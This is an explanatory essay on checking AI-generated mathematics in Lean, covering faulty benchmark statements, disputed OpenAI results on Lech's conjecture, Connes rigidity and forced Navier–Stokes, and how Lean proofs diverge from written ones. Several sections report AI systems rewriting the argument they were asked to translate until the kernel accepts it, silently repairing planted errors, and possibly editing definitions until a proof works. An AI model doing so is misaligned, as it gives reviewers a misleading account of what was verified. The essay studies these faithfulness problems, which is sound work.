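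The programs reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate. Neither number is an error rate, because the same fault can appear several times across the 13 versions of the five benchmarks, which include seven versions of miniF2F. Most findings are warnings, although 42 of the 55 ProverBench warnings that the researchers labelled by hand were real problems. Of the 398 certified findings, 199 are statements declared as axioms in ProverBench. This is a serious fault in a test, because a solver can cite the axiom as its own proof, but it doesn't mean that anyone mistranslated the mathematics.

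In the uncorrected version of ProofNet, the programs certified five faults, whereas Poiroux and colleagues had found 118 faulty entries by hand. A program can certify that a statement is false or empty without knowing what its author meant, but to certify that a true statement is too weak, it needs the written problem and the ability to interpret it. Weak statements are also the ones whose faults a successful proof does not reveal.

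Faults in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 of the certified problems that neither of two provers had been able to solve. After the repairs, one prover solved three of them and the other solved two. Repairing the weakened statements in ProofNet lowered the scores of the provers they tested. If a benchmark has both kinds of fault, their effects could cancel and produce a score that looks about right.

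### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

A reader can check the formal statements of most competition problems in a few minutes. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that Xena reports on is much harder to check, because it needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. For geometric spaces defined by polynomial equations, the conjecture is that certain topological features, called Hodge classes, all come from smaller spaces also defined by polynomials. One of the missing definitions is the cycle class map, which assigns a topological class to each smaller space.

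A mistake in those lines could change whether the conjecture is true. It would be trivially true if the code defined "Hodge class" so strictly that only zero qualified, and false if the cycle class map sent every smaller space to zero. There is no known proof to help confirm that the formal statement is right, so confidence in it depends on reading the definitions and testing them on known cases.

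A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, states that these building blocks are the cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, the alternating groups, the groups of Lie type and 26 exceptions known as sporadic groups. The original proof of this classification takes up about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of 43.1 million lines. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record.

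The statement is in Tau Ceti, a Lean library in which AIs write and review the code while humans control the roadmap. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of the sporadic groups. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked these definitions. He considers Axiom's proof of the statement "by far the strongest evidence that we have" that the statement is correct.

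### When a proof is evidence for its statement

Buzzard's inference works well for one kind of mistake, a faulty definition that leaves a group off the list. In 2024 a member of the Lean community suggested that the sporadic groups should be easy to define, for example by a short list of generators and equations, but that proving anything about the definitions would be much harder. If a mistyped equation made the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, describe a different group, the list would omit the real Monster unless another faulty entry happened to include it. With the Monster missing, the statement would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. The theorem tests all 26 definitions this way because its list must include every finite simple group.

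The inference fails when a definition is too broad. If one of the infinite families also included some groups that are not simple, every simple group would still be on the list and the theorem would still be true. If a family included every finite group, the theorem would be trivial. The length of Axiom's proof is some evidence against this extreme case, since the agents would probably have found a much shorter proof of a trivial statement, but it is no evidence against a family containing a few extra groups.

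Proving that each group on the list is simple and has the right number of elements would help exclude extra groups. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) does this for eight infinite families and 15 of the sporadic groups, not including the Monster. But it constructs the groups separately, so using it to check Axiom's statement would also require a proof that its constructions give the same groups as Tau Ceti's definitions.

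If a system can edit the definitions, it may respond to failing to prove the right theorem by changing them until a proof works. Using a statement that someone else fixed beforehand removes that risk. When an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in July 2026, the conjecture was already in *Formal Conjectures*, so the formal version could be tested against wording written before the result.

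Finally, the inference depends on how likely a proof of the correct statement was. An audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures*, none of them open problems, found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly without becoming easier, four were unprovable and three were weaker than intended. Suppose 100 open problems had the same mix. Count the seven slightly shifted statements as acceptable, and assume that a prover solves 90% of the acceptable statements when they are known theorems but only 1% when they are open problems:

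| Statements | Proofs if they are known theorems | Proofs if they are open problems |
|---|---|---|
| 93 acceptable | 83.7 (90%) | 0.93 (1%) |
| 4 unprovable | 0 | 0 |
| 3 too weak | 3 (assuming 100%) | 1.5 (assuming 50%) |
| Share of proofs that settle a weak statement | 3% | 62% |

The success rates are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values. A proof of a known theorem makes it more likely that the formal statement is right, because the proof rules out unprovable versions. An unexpected proof of a hard open problem may instead make this less likely. This matches the experience of the project's maintainers, who regularly run automated provers on the whole collection and mostly find misformalizations when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs.

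The classification is a known theorem, and Axiom's agents followed a published proof, so Buzzard's remark applies to a favourable case. A less favourable case arose in November 2025, when Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean without human help. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one with a short argument at the level of a competition problem, and its proof did not appear to cover the harder version in the original paper. Before Bloom replied, Buzzard had asked for somebody who knew the problem to confirm that the statement was correct.

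## AI results that prove something other than readers took them to prove

Readers can misunderstand what a proof establishes even when a kernel has accepted it. This has happened, or may have happened, with three prominent OpenAI results from 2026. Some of the Lean code in its October release proves less than the papers it accompanies. A critic denies that OpenAI's formal proof about the Connes rigidity conjecture refutes the conjecture. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof meets the official terms of a million-dollar prize, but many specialists wanted an answer to a different question. Anyone who knows the subject and can read Lean can check whether the code states a paper's main theorem or uses the right definitions, but they can't learn from it which question about fluids matters more.

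### OpenAI's 722 papers

The papers in the October release cover 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the model attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, fewer than a reader would expect on hearing that a model had solved 372 open problems.

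Sources give different figures for how many of the papers come with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard writes on Xena that around 45% do, but he also gives the number of theorems with code as 290, which would be 40% of 722. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete certificate at 42%. These sources may be counting different things, but by any of these counts, more than half the papers have no Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, puts one "Lean" label on each family of related papers. The family about the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, also includes separate papers on other problems of this kind, and the label doesn't show which of the theorems the code covers.

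For about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard's example is Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The multiplicity of a local ring is a whole number that measures how badly behaved a geometric space is near a point. The conjecture is that if a map from a local ring R to a local ring S is well-behaved (technically, "flat"), then the multiplicity of R is at most that of S. OpenAI's paper has a proof for all dimensions, without the restrictions that make the problem easier. But the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is not Lech's conjecture, though Buzzard calls it "already an impressive achievement".

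The proof of Lech's conjecture may still be correct. The kernel has confirmed one result in the paper, and the rest depends on the written argument, as it would for any paper without Lean code. Running more software would not reveal the gap, so someone has to compare the paper with the code. The Lean statement is in a folder of challenges for comparator, the tool that checks whether a proof establishes exactly the statement it was given. That statement is Corollary 5.4, so comparator would correctly report success.

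Buzzard published his finding five weeks after the release. The same day, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested the paper on the homotopy hypothesis as another example. The hypothesis is roughly that a certain kind of algebraic structure captures everything about a shape that survives bending and stretching. theHigherGeometer gave no details, so the suggestion still needs checking.

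### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI never said that its Lean code covered every main theorem. In its announcement of the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it offered formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promised more as they became available. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalizations were incomplete and included what it had. According to the repository's introduction, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, the papers are also at different stages of verification and "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

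That warning is accurate, but a reader could reasonably take it to mean that the main theorem of any paper with Lean code has been formalized. The paper on Lech's conjecture has Lean code, yet its main theorem has not been formalized. OpenAI could have prevented the misunderstanding by listing the number of the theorem that each paper's Lean code proves.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he saw the release's Lean scripts as an implicit justification for treating the results as true, provided that the formal statements match those in the articles. That condition is necessary, but checking it takes work. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody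 had yet done the checks systematically, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

The checks are still worth doing because the model attempted so many problems. If it misread 2% of its 4,000 problems as something easier and solved every one of those, they would account for 80 of the 372 results, or more than a fifth. The 2% is a made-up figure, and many of the misreadings would be obvious to a specialist.

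Some results are quick to check. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge's proof has since superseded it. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistake. Independent checks also replicated the result. A reader with time to examine only a few certificates could start with short statements like this one, then move on to those that depend on new definitions.

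### A wrong sign

OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of the release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 other papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

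None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code, so they are not examples of a misleading certificate. If anything, they support formalizing more, because Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, which a human or model reviewer can easily miss.

They also show how one error can spread through a large release whose papers build on each other. In another paper, OpenAI's model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, but the question for fractions was still open. The new proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other results from the same release, so someone who checked every page would still need to check those two papers. Nobody had confirmed the two results when Leech and colleagues wrote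 about the proof.

If the theorem in a Lean certificate takes another paper's result as a hypothesis, the theorem is conditional, even if the title of the paper presenting the certificate doesn't mention the condition.

### The Connes rigidity conjecture

The Connes result came from an earlier and much smaller release, in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten results found by an internal version of its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean certificate for each argument.

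The conjecture concerns how much of a group can be recovered from an algebra built from it. Multiplying by an element of a group G rearranges the whole group, and one can write that rearrangement as an infinite matrix. These matrices, their combinations and certain limits of them form the group von Neumann algebra, L(G). Much of the information about G can be lost, since Alain Connes proved in the 1970s that a large class of very different groups all have the same algebra.

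He conjectured that if two countable groups have the same algebra and both have two further properties, they are the same group. The first property, abbreviated ICC, is that the group is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. (The conjugates of g are the elements hgh⁻¹.) The second is Kazhdan's property (T). Roughly, whenever a group with this property acts by rotations on a space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, and barely moves some vector, it leaves some nonzero vector exactly where it is.

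MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* summarises OpenAI's counterexample, an infinite list of groups Λ, Γ₀, Γ₁, Γ₂ and so on. All of them are ICC groups with property (T) and have the same algebra, but no two are the same group. They are closely related, since for each n, Γₙ contains a copy of Γ₀ of index 2⁴ⁿ, so 16 shifted copies of Γ₀ fill Γ₁, and 256 fill Γ₂.

Two of these groups are enough to refute the conjecture. Leaving out Lean's exact syntax, the formal statement has to amount to this:

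```
there exist countable groups G and H with
  ICC G,  ICC H,
  PropertyT G,  PropertyT H,
  L G ≅ L H,
  not (G ≅ H)
```

Every term in the theorem needs the right definition, but a definition that is too loose is much worse than one that is too strict. If the code defined property (T) too strictly, the groups would still have the ordinary property and the counterexample would stand. If the code defined it so loosely that every group qualified, the theorem would be true but would follow from what Connes proved in the 1970s. A definition of "the same algebra" that ignored multiplication would also make the theorem far too easy to prove. A reviewer should therefore spend the most time checking whether the definitions are too loose.

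noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a commentary on the August release, covers the mechanical checks. The ten main files contain no `sorry` and no added axioms, and the accompanying data list only Lean's three standard ones. The word `sorry` does appear elsewhere in the repository, but only in challenge files for comparator, where it marks the place for a proof. The commentary leaves the comparison of each formal statement with the conjecture in its title to a human reader, because a mistake there produces a theorem that is "true and off target."

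### Nielsen's objection

J. L. Nielsen claims that the comparison fails in this case. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026) shared the abstract of Nielsen's paper, which is on PhilArchive, a site for philosophy papers. Nielsen reports tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and finding "two independent paths to failure", and concludes that OpenAI's disproof is invalid and the conjecture remains open. Nielsen also formalized both obstacles in Lean, without errors or uses of `sorry`.

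Both sides therefore have Lean code that compiles. Unless Lean is inconsistent, two valid Lean proofs that use the same definitions cannot contradict each other. So if both proofs are valid and rely only on standard axioms, there are three possibilities. OpenAI's definitions could differ from the usual ones, as Nielsen believes. Nielsen's could differ instead. Or Nielsen's theorems could be true without ruling out OpenAI's counterexample, for instance because they assume something that OpenAI's groups don't satisfy. The absence of `sorry` doesn't show which is the case, because a proof of the wrong statement can also be complete.

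To show that the conjecture is open again, Nielsen would also have to find an error in the written proof. If one of the formal definitions is wrong, as Nielsen claims, the Lean certificate does not disprove the conjecture. But the written proof uses the ordinary definitions, so it may still be correct.

MathWorld treats the conjecture as disproved, which seems right for now. OpenAI has a written argument and a certificate that passes the usual mechanical checks, while Nielsen's claim needs confirmation from someone who works on von Neumann algebras. The dispute is factual and should be fairly easy to settle. Nielsen could point to the definition in OpenAI's code that differs from the textbook one, and a specialist could then check whether OpenAI's groups satisfy the textbook version. Of the 37,000 lines, only the final statement and the definitions it uses matter to that question, since the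 kernel has already checked the rest.

### What the Clay Institute asked

In the Navier–Stokes case nobody needs to look for a faulty definition. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000 for the solution of a problem about the equations

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f  and  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity, or internal friction, and f is an external force. The first equation gives the acceleration of each bit of fluid, and the second prevents the fluid from being compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. Real fluids don't do that, so a blow-up would mean the equations sometimes fail to describe them.

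Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, listed four results, any one of which would count as a solution:

| What to prove | In infinite space | In a space that repeats periodically |
|---|---|---|
| With no external force, every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever | A | B |
| For some smooth starting flow and some smooth external force, no smooth solution lasts forever | C | D |

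OpenAI's proof establishes option C. Options A and C can both be true, although most people would read them as opposites and assume that proving one refutes the other. The opposite of A is that a fluid can blow up with no external force. That would imply C, because C allows a force of zero, but C doesn't imply it.

The wording makes both options easier to prove. A proof that flows stay smooth has to cover only the case without a force, rather than every possible force, and a proof that flows can blow up may use a force. This makes sense for a prize that aims to reward any major progress. But flows could stay smooth without a force and still blow up with one, and OpenAI's result falls into this gap between the two options.

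### Whether the force makes it the wrong problem

In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett calls the external force f a loophole. The result can sound trivial because one can choose almost any flow in advance, including one that blows up, and let f be whatever force makes the equations balance.

It isn't, because the force must itself stay smooth. A simpler equation shows why that is hard. Suppose an object's speed x obeys x′ = −x + f, where −x is friction and f is a force. To get the speed x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, one needs

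f = 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t)

This force also becomes infinite at t = 1, so it isn't allowed. The object in this example can never reach infinite speed under a force that stays smooth. If a fluid reaches infinite speed under a smooth force, the infinity must come from the fluid's own motion, although the force may guide that motion. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the method for building such forces. Alpöge and a collaborator had also used their approach for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result less than a day after they announced theirs.

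Córdoba defends the version with a force on physical grounds. "All fluids we know of are under some kind of external force," he told Howlett. This is true, but it supports his case less than it seems to, because the force in OpenAI's proof has a very specific form, chosen to produce a blow-up. Gravity, the most familiar external force, is very different. In a fluid of constant density that fills all of space, uniform gravity changes only the pressure, not the flow.

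Most other groups were working on the version without a force, as Martínez-Zoroa acknowledges. They hoped to find out whether a fluid can blow up by itself. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepts that OpenAI has solved the Clay Institute's problem, but he says "the most important problem is unsolved."

On September 18, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's construction cannot be a first step toward a blow-up without a force. Gradually weakening the force until it disappears would also remove the blow-up, and no extension of the method can avoid this. Howlett reports that the method always needs a contrived force unlike any in the real world. Silvestre takes this to mean that the version with a force was a different problem from the one mathematicians wanted to solve.

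The new proof establishes a limit on one method. It doesn't show that fluids without an external force always stay smooth, and somebody may still find a blow-up by other means. But it removes the best reason to treat OpenAI's result as partial progress on the question most specialists care about.

OpenAI's critics here are in a different position from Nielsen. Silvestre doesn't dispute the proof. He and Córdoba agree about what it establishes but disagree about how much it matters. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, but that is a separate complaint, because the theorem would still include the external force even if the two proofs matched perfectly.

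OpenAI did not adjust the question to suit its answer, because Fefferman wrote option C 26 years earlier. Fixing a statement in advance is the usual protection against an AI system that changes a problem until it can solve it. The protection worked here, but it could not ensure that the statement captured what people would later want to know. "Loophole" is therefore a little unfair to OpenAI, which solved a problem that the Clay Institute had deliberately offered a prize for. The term is fairer as a description of the headlines. "AI solves the Navier–Stokes problem" omits the word "forced", which would have told specialists what to expect. OpenAI's October release includes a family of papers called "Universal computation in forced Navier–Stokes flows", a title that makes clear that an external force acts on the fluid.

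The result has also made specialists take seriously a possibility few had considered, that the equations can blow up, but only with an external force. In that case options A and C would both be true. Proving A would then answer the question most specialists had in mind, by showing that a fluid never blows up without an external force.

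## Formal proofs that follow a different argument from the written proof

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes theorem, about a fluid under an external force, with a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found places where the Lean proof uses a different argument. The theorem still holds, because Lean's kernel accepted a proof of it, but this does not verify the steps in the paper. Mathematicians who want to know why the theorem is true will read the paper, and many will assume that Lean has checked its argument.

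### Revising until the kernel accepts

Bastounis and colleagues describe how they think such differences arise. Someone gives a model a correct Lean statement of a theorem and a written proof, and asks for a Lean proof. The model then works in a loop:

```
input:   X', a faithful Lean version of a theorem
         Y,  a written proof of that theorem
repeat
         revise a Lean proof Y', using Y as a guide
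until    the kernel accepts Y' as a proof of X'
output:  Y'
```

The written proof Y helps the model, but the test for stopping the loop does not compare the Lean proof with Y, so a Lean proof can succeed without keeping any of Y's steps. If Y contains a mistake, a faithful translation can never pass the test, so the model has to change the argument to finish.

Bastounis and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT with GPT-6 Astra. Their first theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They supplied a faulty written proof, in which −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so that

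p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0,

The factorisation of p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² swaps the multiplicities. At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. The next step, "since both factors are nonnegative on the stated domain," is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is nonnegative when x ≥ −1 because both factors are then nonnegative.

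They asked for this argument as Lean code that compiles. The chatbot worked out the correct multiplicities and returned a valid proof. A repaired proof can be as short as this:

```
example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

A faithful translation would have put the exponent on the other factor in the second line. The tactic `ring`, which checks algebraic identities, would then have failed at the step where the written proof goes wrong.

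In the second example, the written proof is correct. The theorem is that if A is a real symmetric matrix, the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is at least 0. The written proof diagonalises A, changing coordinates so that A has its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This doesn't change the trace of A², which is therefore λ₁² + λ₂² + …, a sum of squares.

The chatbot's Lean proof works directly with the entries of A, without changing coordinates. For any square matrix, the trace of A² is the sum of all the products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ. Since A is symmetric, aⱼᵢ equals aᵢⱼ, so this is the sum of the squares of all the entries. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so the written proof gives 9 + 1 = 10, and the Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10.

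The Lean proof is arguably better because it is shorter and needs no theorem about diagonalisation. But a student could not learn from it whether the diagonalisation in the written proof was sound.

### One derivative too many

The first mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues report in the Navier–Stokes proof is in Lemma 8.6. It concerns functions of two variables, y₁ and y₂, that repeat with period 1 in each. Given such a function F with average 0, the paper solves

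(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

for φ and then has to bound the derivatives of φ. According to the paper, the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are enough to bound those of φ up to order m. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

The reason is that the two proofs sum different infinite series. Both write F as a Fourier series, a sum of waves indexed by pairs of integers k = (k₁, k₂). Solving the equation means dividing each wave's coefficient by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number can be close to 0, but its absolute value is at least a positive constant divided by 1 + |k|, so dividing by it increases a coefficient by at most a factor of about 1 + |k|. Taking m derivatives of φ adds m more such factors, and each derivative of F that can be bounded removes one.

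| | Paper | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives of F used | m + 4 | m + 5 |
| Factors left over | m + 1 − (m + 4) = −3 | m + 1 − (m + 5) = −4 |
| Series to add up | 1/(1 + \|k\|)³ | 1/(1 + \|k₁\| + \|k₂\|)⁴ |

Both series converge. The number of pairs k at a distance of about r from the origin grows in proportion to r, so the paper's series behaves like the sum of 1/r² and Lean's like the sum of 1/r³. With only m + 3 derivatives, the series would behave like the sum of 1/r, which is infinite. The paper therefore uses the fewest derivatives that this method allows, and the Lean proof uses one more. The Lean proof relies on a general lemma about Fourier coefficients that needs four more derivatives than the order it is applied at, and the code applies it at order m + 1.

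The Lean theorem's bound needs more information about F than the paper's bound does, so it is weaker and doesn't imply the paper's lemma. Similar theorems elsewhere in the code also use m + 5 derivatives.

A reader can check this case by hand. The calculation above proves the paper's version as long as (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂ is never too small. Multiplying this expression by k₂ − k₁ − √2k₁ gives (k₂ − k₁)² − 2k₁², a whole number that cannot be 0 because √2 is irrational. The product is therefore at least 1 in absolute value. Since |k₂ − k₁ − √2k₁| is at most a constant times |k|, the absolute value of the original expression is at least a positive constant divided by |k|. So Lemma 8.6 appears to be right about the four derivatives, although Lean did not check that claim.

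### A different bound by a different method

The second mismatch is larger. A later part of the paper proves that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. It takes the difference w between their velocities and the difference π between their pressures, and multiplies by a smooth cutoff function χ that fades to 0 outside a region of size R. The cutoff creates an error at the edge of the region, and inequality (10.19), the "pressure-flux bound", limits this error:

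```
Paper:  |∫ π w·∇χ|  ≤  C/R · [ (B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(-3/4)·B^(3/4) ]
Lean:   |∫ π w·∇χ|  ≤  C · [ (B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(-7/4)·B^(3/4) ]
```

Here B measures the size of w inside the region, A measures the size of the gradient of w, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on R. The last terms agree, but the first terms do not, and the paper's bound does not involve A.

The two proofs also use different methods. Both recover the pressure from the velocity with operators called Riesz transforms. The paper bounds the pressure directly, which requires a theorem, cited from a published source, about how these operators affect a function's L^(3/2) norm, one of many ways to measure a function's size. The Lean proof splits the integral differently and moves the operators onto the other factor. It then needs only their effect on the L² norm, which is much easier to establish, but returning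 from that norm to the required one introduces a derivative of w, and A comes from that derivative. The model may have chosen this route to avoid formalizing the harder theorem, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

Bastounis and colleagues call the two bounds hard to compare. The paper has another inequality that bounds B from above in terms of A, but removing A from Lean's version would require a lower bound on B in terms of A. The difference may not matter much for the proof. If B is at most about a constant times A, as one would expect here, then for large A the first term in each bound is at most about A^(3/2)/R, and either bound would be enough. The Lean bound is slightly stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in time and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

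The researchers found these mismatches by telling ChatGPT which lemma they were worried about and asking it to compare the paper with the code. Each comparison took a little over three minutes. The prompts were leading because they opened with the researchers' concern that the translation was unfaithful, so the manual check that followed was essential. The researchers call that check "delicate and highly time consuming." They expect more mismatches, both in this proof and in OpenAI's separate proof about the Euler equations, which they examined only briefly.

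### What the paper can still claim

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the lemmas in OpenAI's paper need the same refereeing as those in any other paper, but they do not say that the paper is wrong. Their conclusion seems right, though some readers understood the release quite differently.

A blog post written the day after the announcement, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates how long it would have taken people to formalize the paper. It starts from an old rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page, assumes that a research page takes 20 times as long, and arrives at 132,800 hours for 166 pages, which it compares with the 17 hours that OpenAI's system needed. But the estimate is for translating the paper page by page, and OpenAI's system had an easier job because it could replace any page that was hard to translate.

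OpenAI's wording allows this misunderstanding without quite asserting it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) offers "both a writeup of the proof and a formalization in Lean," which suggests that both contain the same proof. OpenAI describes the code repository as containing formalizations of the paper's "results," which is accurate if the word refers only to the main theorems. A team of agents running an internal model found the proof in about 88 hours, and then a different model, GPT-6 Astra, produced the Lean version. OpenAI did not explain what instructions Astra had or whether anyone compared its code with the paper. The company does not seem to have answered the critique publicly.

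However, Bastounis and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that a correct formal proof gives no information about whether the written one is correct. If the theorem is true, the paper cannot contain the kind of error authors fear most, one that makes the theorem false. The Lean code also contains a close variant of Lemma 8.6, so the lemma is unlikely to be badly wrong. This is some evidence for the lemma, though much weaker than a certificate.

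OpenAI could also fix this fairly easily by changing the paper. It could replace m + 4 with m + 5 in Lemma 8.6, substitute the Lean argument for the one behind (10.19), and then check that the later steps still work. The paper would be slightly less sharp, but those two steps would correspond to something the kernel has checked.

### Planting errors in written proofs

Two small examples and two lemmas can't show how often models replace the argument they are supposed to translate. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured this by changing written proofs and checking whether the change appeared in the Lean version. They used 744 problems, 244 from the miniF2F benchmark and 500 from MATH-500, and made three kinds of edit:

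- A number edit replaces a number with a nearby one. "From 2x + 3 = 17 we get 2x = 14" might become "we get 2x = 16."
- A symbol edit reverses an operator or relation, such as + to − or ≤ to ≥.
- A step deletion removes the justification for a step but leaves its conclusion.

Gui and colleagues made 2,637 edits, some to the theorem rather than the proof. They counted a translation as faithful if it contained the edited version or, after a deletion, left the gap open, and as reverted if it restored the original. They excluded translations that did neither, such as those that never mentioned the edited number.

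They tested seven systems. Four are models that normally search for proofs of a given Lean statement, Gemini 3.1 Pro is a general-purpose model, and ProofBridge and ProofFlow are specialised systems for translating proofs. These are the shares of faithful translations after edits to the miniF2F proofs:

| System | Number edits | Symbol edits | Step deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 7.3% | 3.6% | 42.6% |
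| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 8.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3% | 7.9% | 25.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1% | 2.6% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 8.3% | 21.4% |
| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 44.9% | 13.6% |
| ProofFlow | 32.6% | 27.0% | 28.6% |

Across both sets of problems, the five systems not built for translation followed number and symbol edits only 6.3% of the time on average. ProofBridge followed them 41.8% of the time and ProofFlow 26.1%. Even ProofBridge corrected some glaring mistakes instead of following them. In one edited proof, the instruction was to rewrite 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2².

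The smallest Kimina model's high score on deletions is misleading because in about two thirds of its "faithful" translations, it left the proof empty. Without those, its score falls to 12.9%. ProofBridge was the best system at copying an altered number and the worst at leaving a gap open, so following the text and not filling in its gaps seem to be separate skills.

Every system followed edits to the theorem more often than edits to the proof. On miniF2F, ProofBridge followed changed numbers in the theorem 78.6% of the time, about twice its rate for changed numbers in the proof. Gui and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to write whatever fits the theorem. The model therefore tries to fit a number changed in the theorem, while one changed in the proof conflicts with everything around it. Gemini, however, restored the original theorem in most cases, perhaps because it recognised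 a well-known problem.

These figures probably understate what the models could do. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, and code containing 2x = 16 as a proved step would not. A model that restored 14 therefore followed one instruction by breaking another, and Gui and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts might help. The standard for deletions is also strict, because a single short tactic that fills the gap counts as a reversion. But people usually ask for code that compiles, so the figures are a fair guide to what they get. The test did not include the strongest current models, although GPT-6 Astra made the same kind of repair to the cubic.

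Suppose someone uses such a translation to proofread written proofs of true theorems, and half of the proofs contain a wrong number. Assume that the model produces a valid Lean proof for 50% of the sound proofs. For the flawed ones, assume that it restores the right number 94% of the time and then succeeds at the same 50% rate, which gives a valid Lean proof for 47%. About 48% of the written proofs that appear to pass, or 47/(50 + 47), are then flawed, barely below the 50% before the test. With a system that restores the number 58% of the time, as ProofBridge did, the share is still 37%.

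Gui and colleagues also reworded correct proofs without changing the mathematics. ProofBridge beat Gemini by 4.1 points on the original miniF2F wording but lost to it on all four rewordings. So if a proof fails to translate, its author can't conclude much from that either, because the wording may be the cause.

### A formal proof without a paper

Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Levent Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres points out that this avoids the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes release, since no written proof was released for the code to differ from. The Lean community certified the code the next day.

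Alpöge's proof was certified, but nobody could read it. On the day Alpöge announced it, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a readable 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Within about eight hours, several people had reported problems in the draft that AI models had helped them find, so it might not work.

Michael Rubinstein published a 164-page guide to the Lean proof, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one day after the proof's release and a 265-page version the next day. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, in the style of classical number theory. He deduces the hypothesis from two estimates, which he proves from published theorems, and one main inequality. The inequality is an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes.

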